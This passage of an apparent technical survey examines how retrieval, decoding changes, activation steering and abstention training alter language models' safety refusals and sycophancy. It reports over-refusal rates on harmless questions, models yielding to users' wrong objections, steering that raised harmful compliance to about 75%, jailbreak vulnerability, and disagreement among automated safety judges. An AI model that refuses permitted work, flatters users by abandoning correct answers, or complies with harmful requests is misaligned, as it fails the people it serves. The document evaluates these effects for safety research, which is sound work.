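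The benchmark only partly supports the finding that safe documents cause harmful answers. Qwen gave harmful replies clearly more often with on-topic documents than without documents, and Phi did so slightly more often. The other three models returned to roughly their original rates or below.

The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded on-topic documents that answered even part of the question. The earlier study counted a passage as unsafe only if two models both flagged it, so some of its "safe" passages may have contained part of an answer. The benchmark also leaves out requests to write harmful content, for which a model can misuse harmless material.

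Random documents gave the lowest rates for every model, which suggests that a longer prompt isn't enough to weaken refusals. But the prompt told the models to answer only from the documents, and random documents gave a model that followed this instruction nothing to base an answer on. The conditions also differed in length. In the one full example the paper describes, the random documents total about 8,000 characters and the on-topic ones about 34,000. A product that handles much longer texts needs its own test, perhaps with *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark whose samples average more than 5,000 words.

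### Separate unwillingness from inability

A model that declines a harmful request only because its documents lack the answer may comply once someone adds the right one. In one example from Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Phi refused a question on safety grounds when it had no documents, but when it had random ones, it replied that they didn't contain the information. The second reply is also harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the danger.

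Without documents, the five models answered only 4% to 10% of the harmless questions correctly, so many of their failures on the harmful ones may also have been due to ignorance rather than refusal. Llama's rise from 6.4% to 41.3% therefore shows how much more harmful information the whole system gives out, but not how much less willing the model became to refuse.

The same problem explains Gemma-7B's apparently good result in the first table. The model was bad at using documents. When An, Zhang and Dredze gave it harmless questions and passages containing the answers, it declined 22% of the questions and got only 42.5% right. The other ten models each declined fewer than 5% and got at least 63% right.

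An evaluator labelling the reason for a refusal can follow the guidelines in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), under which annotators ignore phrases such as "As an AI". The automated labels in *RAG-Safety-Bench* matched those of each of two human annotators on only about 85% of 100 replies. Most of the disagreements were over replies that cited missing information and then answered anyway.

The reason the model gives for declining may also not be the real one. A more direct test is to add the answer to the documents and ask again. If the model still declines, missing information can't be the reason.

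### Safety judges disagree

Most of these results depend on automated judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured how well three of them agree using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. LlamaGuard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, while ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

The three judges flagged similar shares of replies as unsafe overall (14%, 20% and 17%), but their rates differed widely on some subjects. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33% of replies and LlamaGuard 16%. For fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for only four kinds of harm, and fraud isn't one of them, so a developer who relied on it to test a banking assistant could miss nearly all unsafe replies about fraud. The four conditions differed in broadly similar ways under all three judges, so comparisons between conditions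 are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

Showing the documents to the judge adds another source of error. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges on the same harmful questions with and without harmless retrieved documents. The verdict on the question changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Verdicts on models' replies changed in 8.4% of cases. In a hand-checked sample of 150 of these changes, 64% were for the worse.

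An increase of a few points after adding retrieval could therefore come from the judge. To avoid this, evaluators should show the judge only the user's question and the reply in every condition, and hand-check a sample of the replies on which two judges disagree.

### Harmful-looking passages can cause over-refusal

Retrieval can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) built a test for this, called RagRefuse, in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The test pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, and varies the number and position of the harmful ones. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, law, finance, computer security and other subjects.

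Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and most often on questions about chemistry. It rarely refused harmless questions when every passage was harmless.

Few products would have a rate as high as 53.4%, because 12 of the test's 15 arrangements include at least one harmful passage. In the first study, Wikipedia searches returned an unsafe passage for only 5.3% of questions, even though all the questions were harmful. The risk is greater for a product that searches the open web or a collection of crime reports.

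Some of the refusals may be abstentions. The prompt limited the models to the passages, and when every passage was harmful, the answer to the harmless question may have been missing. The grading instructions list "I don't have" and "I'm unable to" as typical openings of a refusal, so an abstention could be graded as one. An evaluator could separate the two by including a passage that answers the question in every set, then comparing refusals with and without a harmful passage beside it.

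Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's rate to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero by steering the models' activations towards those for questions the models answered. They chose the steering settings using part of the test set, so the rates may be higher on new questions. They also don't report how often the steered models refused harmful questions, so the models may now answer some that they should refuse.

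## Check decoding changes and activation steering for altered safety refusals

A developer can also make a model more factual by changing how it computes an answer, without retrieved documents and with little or no training. These methods need access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities, so they mostly suit open models. The papers that introduced them mainly tested whether answers became more truthful. Later experiments showed that steering can make safety refusals much more or much less common.

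### DoLa boosts tokens that gain probability in later layers

Researchers can read a next-token prediction from a model's middle layers as well as its last one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the later layers.

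DoLa rewards that rise. Let $q_N(x)$ be the probability of token $x$ at the last layer and $q_M(x)$ its probability at an earlier layer. The token's score is

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x)\ge 0.1\,\max_w q_N(w)\\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For each new token, the method chooses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, then turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 45% at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 10% to 40%. The ratios are 1 and 4, so "Olympia" gets 80% if no other token passes the cut-off. Without the cut-off, the method could favor a token whose probability rose only from one in a million to one in a thousand.

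The 80% reflects growth in probability between layers, so a product that uses token probabilities to measure confidence should take them from the unmodified last layer or recalibrate them. Chuang and colleagues tested truthfulness, reasoning and chat quality, but not calibration or safety refusals.

Their results do show how abstention changed. TruthfulQA's 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Its scoring counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, so we can split the published scores into three groups.

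| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 3.5% → 1.3% | 69.6% → 57.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.4% → 4.2% | 61.2% → 51.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 30.8% → 7.3% | 37.5% → 43.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 15.4% → 5.1% | 49.8% → 45.7% |

The 33B model gave more false answers with DoLa than without it, although the paper describes the gain in truthfulness as consistent. DoLa reduced the share of questions the model answered with "I have no comment" from 38.1% to 8.2%. The original model declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, for example, while the DoLa version replied that they make it harder to hide. Per 100 questions, DoLa added about 17 informative true answers and 6 false ones. That is an improvement unless a false answer does almost three times as much harm as an informative true answer does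 good.

An older method, contrastive decoding, compares the model with a smaller model instead of with its own earlier layer. It had the opposite effect on the 33B model, raising the rate of "I have no comment" answers to 62.7% and lowering false answers to 18.5%. Random abstention at that rate would have left about 23% false answers. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the method amplified the phrase "I have no comment" because the prompt mentions it and the larger model follows instructions better than the smaller one.

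DoLa contrasts predictions from two layers of a model and amplifies the differences between them, which may reflect factual knowledge or a tendency to refuse. It could therefore strengthen or weaken safety refusals, depending on the layers at which a refusal becomes likely. This is only a prediction from the formula, and it could not be tested on the original LLaMA models because they had no safety training.

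DoLa had few other drawbacks. It slowed generation by 1% to 8% and made models more likely to repeat themselves, so the researchers added a repetition penalty. GPT-4 rated its chat answers higher than those from ordinary decoding, especially for the 13B and 33B models, and scores on school maths rose by 1 to 3 points for the three larger models.

### Context-aware decoding strengthens the effect of the documents

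Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with a document $c$ and once without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, combine the two sets of logits, which are the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid c,x)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary decoding. With $\alpha=1$, each token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without the document.

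Suppose a model has learned that Argentina won two World Cups, and the document reports a third. Without the document, the model gives "Two" a probability of 80% and "Three" 10%. With it, "Two" falls to 50% and "Three" rises to 40%, so "Two" is still the more likely answer. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha=1$ raises "Three" to about 84% if we ignore all other tokens.

On questions with ordinary supporting documents, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 11B, which already answered 85.5% correctly, fell to 82.5%. The largest gains came on NQ-Swap, where LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. For this test, the researchers replaced the right name in each document with a random one and counted the model as correct if it repeated the replacement. In the tests of misleading passages described earlier, Setiawan counted the same behaviour as a failure. It is a failure in a product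 only if the product's documents are less reliable than the model's memory.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found a similar problem when activation steering was used to make models follow documents. The steered models kept their fluency, their benchmark scores and their accuracy on questions without documents, but they were more likely to make mistakes when given irrelevant or misleading text.

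Shi, Han and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on summaries and question answering, so its effects on abstention and refusals can only be inferred. Irrelevant documents made Zhou and colleagues' model abstain on questions it could answer, and context-aware decoding would probably amplify that. It could also amplify the harm from a document that contains the answer to a dangerous request. The position of a safety instruction may also matter, because the formula strengthens an instruction that appears only in $c$, but not one that appears in both runs. Developers should therefore test refusals with the exact prompt layout their product will use.

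### ITI trades some informative answers for truthful ones

Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers selected attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, first trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, while many did no better than chance. They kept the best $K$ heads and, for each one, calculated the direction $\theta$ from the average false answer to the average true one. While the model runs, ITI shifts those heads along their directions:

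$$a_h'=a_h+\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $a_h$ is the normal output of head $h$, and $a_h'$ is the output the model uses instead. The added term shifts the head's output by $\alpha$ standard deviations ($\sigma_h$) along its truthful direction. ITI does not change the other heads. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and $\alpha=15$.

They report the share of truthful answers and the product of that share and the share of informative answers. Dividing the product by the truthful share gives the informative share.

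| Model | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32% → 49% | 97% → 89% |
| Alpaca | 33% → 67% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 56% → 89% | 93% → 84% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Steering doubled Alpaca's truthfulness with almost no drop in informative answers, while Vicuna's informative answers fell by 9 points. As Li and colleagues raised the steering strength $\alpha$ on LLaMA-7B, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell. They advise developers to choose the strength based on how much they want to avoid false answers.

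Putting a few worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a higher combined score (49.5%) than ITI (43.5%). Using both gave 51.4%.

Li and colleagues also tested steering the heads in a random direction. Truthfulness stayed almost unchanged at 32.3%, so disturbing the heads was not enough to improve the answers. They didn't measure safety refusals or test whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. ITI made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, with Vicuna's average loss rising from 2.63 to 3.36.

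### Strong steering towards truth weakened refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the missing safety test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using ITI and TruthX, a related method that finds a truthful direction in a compressed representation of the activations. Both methods made the model's answers to TruthfulQA more truthful, but also made it comply with harmful requests more often. With ITI, Llama-2-Chat models complied with 26% of the harmful requests in AdvBench at 7 billion parameters, 9% at 13 billion and 21% at 70 billion. The paper gives no rates for those models without ITI, so we can't calculate the increases.

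Mahmoud and colleagues then learned a single direction associated with wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from it at several strengths.

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
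| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At strength 2, the model answered at most 10 more questions correctly and complied with about 7 more of AdvBench's roughly 500 harmful requests. Either change could be due to chance. At strength 3, the gain in accuracy was large enough to be useful, but the model complied with more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. A developer who tested only strength 2 would conclude that the method was almost harmless, without noticing that it barely improved accuracy at that strength. No strength in the table clearly improves accuracy while keeping refusals intact.

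These numbers don't apply to other methods, because each method measures strength differently. ITI worked best at a strength of 15, while *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) used TruthX at a strength of 4.5 on ten layers of Llama-2-7B. A developer has to measure benefit and harm at each setting.

The harmful compliance rates may be somewhat too high. An automated judge decided which replies were unsafe, and one of the published "successful attacks" under ITI is a tutorial on lighting a campfire, with advice on keeping the fire under control. Errors like this can't explain a rise from 0.8% to 74.8%, though.

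Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the same attention heads carry information about both hallucination and refusal. They found considerable overlap between the heads that supported wrong answers and those that supported refusals, and disturbing the shared heads increased harmful compliance. However, they looked for refusal heads using prompts on which their steering had already produced harmful replies, so the overlap may be smaller on harmful requests in general.

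### Check that the edit hasn't just damaged the model

A large edit might weaken refusals just by disrupting the model. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a coherence score for their steered models or a comparison with random directions of equal size. Some of their published replies open with garbled words such as "I'm't" but then read fluently, which suggests only mild damage, though a few examples aren't enough to be sure.

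If the intervention adds $m\,\hat r$ to the activations, where $\hat r$ is a unit vector in the truthful direction, a developer can run the control by adding $m\,\hat u$ at the same layers for several random unit vectors $\hat u$. If harmful compliance rises just as much, the cause is the size of the disturbance. If it rises only with $\hat r$, the shared-representation hypothesis becomes more likely. Raters should also score the coherence of ordinary replies at each strength $m$.

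Another safeguard is to limit how much steering changes the model's predictions on ordinary requests. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when the steered and original models give every token the same probability. They discarded any setting with an average above 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Li and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 1.41 for ITI on Vicuna, but they used web text, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.1 limit.

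Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on three small models. Across the whole benchmark, social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most. When steering reduced hallucination, it usually had only small side effects, and reasoning scores hardly changed. But when they steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting or going beyond supplied documents, it complied with some harmful requests, showed much more explicit bias and made worse moral judgements. This happened even with *conditional steering*, which steers the model only on prompts that resemble a chosen set.

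Steering methods with the same aim also had different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two to reduce unsupported claims by Llama-3.1-8B. One also reduced errors about supplied documents, while the other increased them. A safety result for one steering method is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same model.

Tests also need to include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, as well as plainly worded harmful requests. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to reduce over-refusal, the models still refused plainly worded harmful requests but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This happened even with methods explicitly designed to preserve refusals.

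### Protecting refusal features during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a remedy that applies to fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identify features linked to refusal, remove any also linked to hallucination, and protect the rest during training.

At each training step, part of the gradient $g$ would alter the protected features, so the method subtracts that part:

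$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_S(g)$$

Here $S$ is the space spanned by the refusal features, and $\Pi_S(g)$ is the part of the gradient that lies in it. The model can still learn from the new data, but only through changes that have no component in $S$.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions. For the second pair of safety results, they added 10% harmful examples to the training data.

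| Training | Average accuracy, clean data | AdvBench / StrongREJECT compliance, clean data | AdvBench / StrongREJECT compliance, 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% / 0.3% | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% / 1.0% | 55.2% / 57.5% |
| Protecting refusal features | 75.1% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 1.9% |
| Protecting random features | – | 3.1% / 0.6% | 40.0% / 23.0% |

The remedy mattered most when the training data contained harmful examples. The random features show that the choice of features did most of the work. On clean data, ordinary LoRA training had done little damage in the first place. (The paper also claims a 19-point gain in accuracy over full fine-tuning, but the individual scores in its table imply about 6.)

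The method also raised one TruthfulQA score from 34.8% to 36.5%. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't apply it to the steering that had caused the harmful compliance, or to ITI or TruthX. Those methods change activations while the model runs, so there is no gradient to correct. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so they didn't measure whether protecting refusals increased over-refusal.

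### Preventative steering gave the opposite result

A more recent audit found that *preventative steering*, used against hallucination, made models refuse harmful requests more often. In this method, the developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then removes it before using the model. As a simplified example, suppose the training data would normally move the activations 10 units towards hallucination. If the vector supplies 6 of those units, training only has to change the weights enough to supply the other 4, and only those 4 remain after the developer removes the vector.

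Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers, with and without a hallucination vector. The table shows the models' compliance with harmful requests from the HarmBench set. For comparison, the last column shows copies fine-tuned on sycophantic answers without a vector.

| Model | Hallucinated data, no vector | Hallucinated data, strongest vector | Sycophantic data, no vector |
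|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% |

MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who checked only those measures would have missed the large change in safety.

The two studies started from very different models, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Mahmoud and colleagues. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which complied with only 0.8% of harmful requests before steering, so its safety had little room to improve. Tang and colleagues started from models that had just been trained on hallucinated answers. Copies trained on sycophantic answers complied far less often, which suggests that the hallucinated data weakened refusals. Perhaps examples that always supply an answer, even a false one, teach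 a model not to decline. Adding the vector during training may have prevented some of this effect.

The two studies also applied steering at different times. Mahmoud and colleagues steered a trained model away from hallucination while it ran, whereas Tang and colleagues steered a model towards hallucination during training and then tested it without steering. The two groups also derived their vectors differently, so the vectors may represent different things.

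The audit doesn't show that preventative steering makes a model both safer and more factual. With the strongest vector, the models still scored between 70% and 95% for hallucination, with Llama-3.1-8B the highest. Most of the safety improvement came at strengths where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. Llama's harmful compliance was lower at an intermediate strength (14.5%) than at the highest one. Each result comes from a single training run.

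The improvement didn't extend to every safety test. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, compliance levelled off at about 25% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model and 37% to 43% for the larger one. Sycophancy vectors, covered in the next section, had smaller effects that varied between tests.

Tang and colleagues also steered the original models away from hallucination during generation, but measured only hallucination and coherence. Llama's coherence fell to 40% at the highest steering strength. This makes the earlier study's lack of a coherence score more worrying, although it used different models and vectors. Settling the disagreement requires measuring refusals in four versions of one model: the original, the original steered during generation, a fine-tuned copy, and a copy fine-tuned with the vector.

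### What a shared direction does and doesn't prove

The strongest evidence that abstention and safety refusal overlap is still the cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found with matched prompts. At that similarity, moving activations 10 units along the abstention direction also moves them 7 to 8 units along the refusal direction.

Similar wording alone doesn't explain the overlap, because the activations for the two kinds of declined prompt were less alike than those for their acceptable counterparts. The overlap also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B (0.78) and Gemma-3-12B (0.72). These figures come from the layer with the greatest overlap, so they are upper estimates for the whole network.

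Son and colleagues next trained simple classifiers on the activations. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their twins also sorted 80% to 86% of the abstention prompts correctly. A classifier trained on the abstention prompts sorted only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared signal, while abstention relies more on signals of its own. For instance, an abstention classifier might partly learn to recognise made-up names, which wouldn't help it identify a dangerous request.

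A classifier can show that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Son and colleagues therefore added each direction to the activations for acceptable prompts, with random directions as a control. Adding either direction generally made the models decline more often, so the directions affect behaviour. But the cosine didn't predict the size of the effect. The Llama and Qwen models that Son and colleagues had trained to decline had almost identical cosines (0.745 and 0.750), yet steering increased refusals much more in Llama.

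These directions also separate declining from answering, which isn't the same as separating truth from falsehood. A model can become more truthful by abstaining more or by answering more questions correctly, but a developer can't infer from either change whether safety refusals will strengthen or weaken. ITI made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often, but it increased harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because the models differ, these results don't decisively show that more abstention can accompany weaker safety refusals.

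### The order of training changes both kinds of refusal

Son and colleagues also trained models on abstention and safety requests, in both orders. As the earlier section on abstention training described, the second order made Llama decline many more harmless prompts. The full results show that it also made all three models decline more harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests declined, abstention first | Harmful requests declined, safety first | Harmless prompts declined, abstention first | Harmless prompts declined, safety first |
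|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69% | 95% | 15% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 95% | 18% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 92% | 32% | 84% |

When abstention training came last, refusals of harmful requests rose by 19 to 30 points, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 48 to 60. This looks more like a general increase in refusing than a better ability to recognise danger. The models' rate of correct answers on TriviaQA was also 4 to 24 points lower than with the other training order.

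Training on both sets of examples at once didn't solve the problem either. The resulting Llama model declined about as many harmful and harmless prompts as the one that learned abstention first, but its TriviaQA accuracy was only 38%, compared with 57% for the other model. For a developer who wants to add abstention to a model that already refuses harmful requests, the best-supported option is to follow the abstention training with another round of safety training that includes harmless prompts with full answers.

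## Check whether the model yields to users or ignores their evidence

A factuality intervention could make a model more or less likely to change its answer when a user objects. None of the studies of abstention training and factuality tuning described above tested this by having a user dispute a correct answer. Studies that changed a model's internals, its decoding or the documents it is given provide more direct evidence, but their results are mixed.

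Gao and colleagues generally saw less sycophancy after damping the neurons that predict hallucination. But *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that context-aware decoding increased sycophancy. With this method, a model adopted a user's unsupported wrong answer 40.6% of the time on TruthfulQA, up from 25.2%, and 47.3% of the time on NQ-Swap, up from 22.7%. This is probably because the method can amplify a user's opinion as easily as a document.

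### Documents give only partial protection

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from US government climate assessments. The experts who wrote the assessments gave each claim a confidence level, from low to very high, and the models had to choose the same level. In some conditions, the user asserted a wrong level, questioned the right one, or said that leading climate scientists disagreed with it.

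The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy when the user cited scientists. Each row adds more text from the assessment.

| Text in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 4.3% |
| Plus the supporting evidence | 38.1% |
| Plus the gaps in the research | 35.8% |
| Plus the experts' explanation of their confidence | 58.6% |

Documents clearly helped this model. But even with the text in the last row, which largely gave the answer away, the model chose the wrong level for about four claims in ten, though it may have missed some of those without any pressure. With only the claim and no pressure, it scored 52.9%, slightly below the 54% it would have scored by always answering "high".

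Other models had different weaknesses. Llama-3's accuracy on the bare claims fell only slightly when the user cited scientists (31.8% to 28.3%), but it fell to 14.7% when the user just questioned the right answer. In the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, adding the research gaps was associated with more yielding to users. This is a problem for anyone building a careful product, because honest sources include their own uncertainties. The prompts contained fixed passages, so a system that does its own searches needs a separate test.

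### Measure yielding and updating on different questions

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure unsupported yielding and warranted updating as two separate rates:

$$\text{yielding rate}=\frac{\text{right first answers dropped after an unsupported objection}}{\text{all right first answers}}$$

$$\text{updating rate}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after good evidence}}{\text{all wrong first answers}}$$

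In their example of yielding, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician. The user says that doesn't sound right and asks if the model is sure, and the model changes its answer to "poet". In their example of updating, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of Violin Concerto No. 1. The user supplies a note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name, and the model changes its answer to Bruch. (Several composers wrote a Violin Concerto No. 1, so the note also clarifies an ambiguous question.)

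Other papers use different names for these changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong under pushback "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". Adding the two together would count useful corrections as failures.

Abstentions need their own labels here too. If a model says "musician" and then changes its answer to "I don't know", the first formula counts that as yielding, although the model hasn't told the user anything false. If it starts with "I don't know" and answers correctly after reading a note, the second formula counts that as a corrected wrong answer. Abstention training could make both sequences more common and so change both rates without changing how the model responds to pressure or evidence.

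### Unsure models are easier to sway

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts how readily it changes its answer. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2\hat p(a)$$

Here $\hat p(a)$ is the share of tries on which the model chose option $a$. $H$ is 0 if the model chose the same option every time, and 1 if it split evenly between two options. The researchers then showed the model a new option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that and its original answer. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average.

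| Subject | Same answer every time ($H=0$) | Answers varied ($H>0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The size of the effect depended on the model. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its answers had been consistent and 77% when they had varied. Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time on business questions in both cases.

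Uncertainty explains only part of the switching, since models often abandoned answers they had given every time they were asked. Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training, but they didn't test versions of the models from before that training. They also counted switches from wrong first answers, so their figures don't measure the yielding rate defined above.

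These results suggest that abstention training could affect yielding in two opposite ways. It could remove the answers that a user can most easily overturn. Mistral 3.2 24B switched on 19.8% of all economics questions but on only 13.5% of those it had answered consistently. If training made it abstain on all the others, its switch rate would fall by about a third without it getting any better at resisting pressure. But training could also make the model less sure of the answers it still gave, and it might then yield on those more often. To tell these effects apart, an evaluator should compare the model before and after training on questions that both versions answer correctly.

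Models generally switched answers more often when the new option was one they had found plausible themselves, or when the prompt attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of economists. A test that uses only implausible suggestions from anonymous users will underestimate how often models yield.

### Training against pressure can make a model ignore evidence

Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in the section on long answers, to train four small models to keep their right answers under pressure. They also trained other copies with additional examples in which the model corrected a wrong answer after reading evidence. In the tests, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, or supplied accurate evidence. The evidence appeared either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.

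The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A good result has a negative number for yielding and positive numbers for updating.

| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Both skills | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
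| | Both skills | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Both skills | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Both skills | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, the reduction in yielding did not justify the loss in error correction. On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the original model yielded 91% of the time and corrected 80% of its wrong answers after reading a note. If the original model's rates were similar on the test questions, the trained model still yielded more than half the time but corrected only about a quarter of its errors. A developer who measured only yielding would have recorded a large improvement.

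True-or-false questions may exaggerate the conflict between resisting pressure and updating on evidence. When there are only two possible answers, a model that becomes reluctant to change its answer will do less of both yielding and updating, regardless of what it has learned about evidence. On PopQA, where answers are open-ended, training the same model only to resist pressure made it better at both resisting pressure and updating on evidence.

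Training on both skills improved all three measures in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Some failures were small. For example, Gemma-3-4B failed on EX-FEVER only because its score for updating from a note fell by half a point. Qwen3-8B did worst, improving on all three measures in only one of the four question sets. It already yielded less than the other models before training, and training it only to resist pressure made it yield more on all four sets. A developer should therefore measure the original model first, since it may not need this training.

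To look for an explanation, Ma and colleagues compared the activation shifts caused by pressure and by evidence. The shifts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 for every combination of model and question set. Many neurons contributed to both behaviours. However, the researchers measured each shift by comparing a conversation that had a follow-up message with one that had none, so some of the similarity could come from receiving any second message. Testing a neutral follow-up would have helped to rule this out.

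Removing the shared part of the two directions before steering helped a little. In a test that used only TruthfulQA, 10 of 36 settings improved both kinds of updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

He and colleagues had more success by adjusting the model's attention to individual words in the prompt. They first have the model quote the parts that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. As the model answers, they reduce its attention to the pressure and increase its attention to the information. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on prompts in which a document supported one answer and the user insisted on another. With this method, the model followed the user on 5.5% of these questions, down from 22.5%, and followed the document on 58.2%, up from 44.0%.

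The method needs access to the model's internals and one extra model call per answer. Like NQ-Swap, its benchmark also counts following deliberately false documents as success. Still, the result shows a model can become less responsive to pressure and more responsive to documents at the same time.

### Sycophancy may be a form of excessive updating

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model that gives in to a user is treating the user's claim like any other new information in its prompt, but giving it too much weight. If so, anything that makes a model less responsive to users may also make it less responsive to evidence.

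Researchers measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less willing to accept a correction. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and then received the right answer as a suggestion, while in the other half it had first answered correctly and then received a wrong suggestion. Even if Opus 5 rejected every wrong suggestion from a source, it accepted at most about 54% of the right ones. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem. It accepted 98% of the sources' suggestions overall, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

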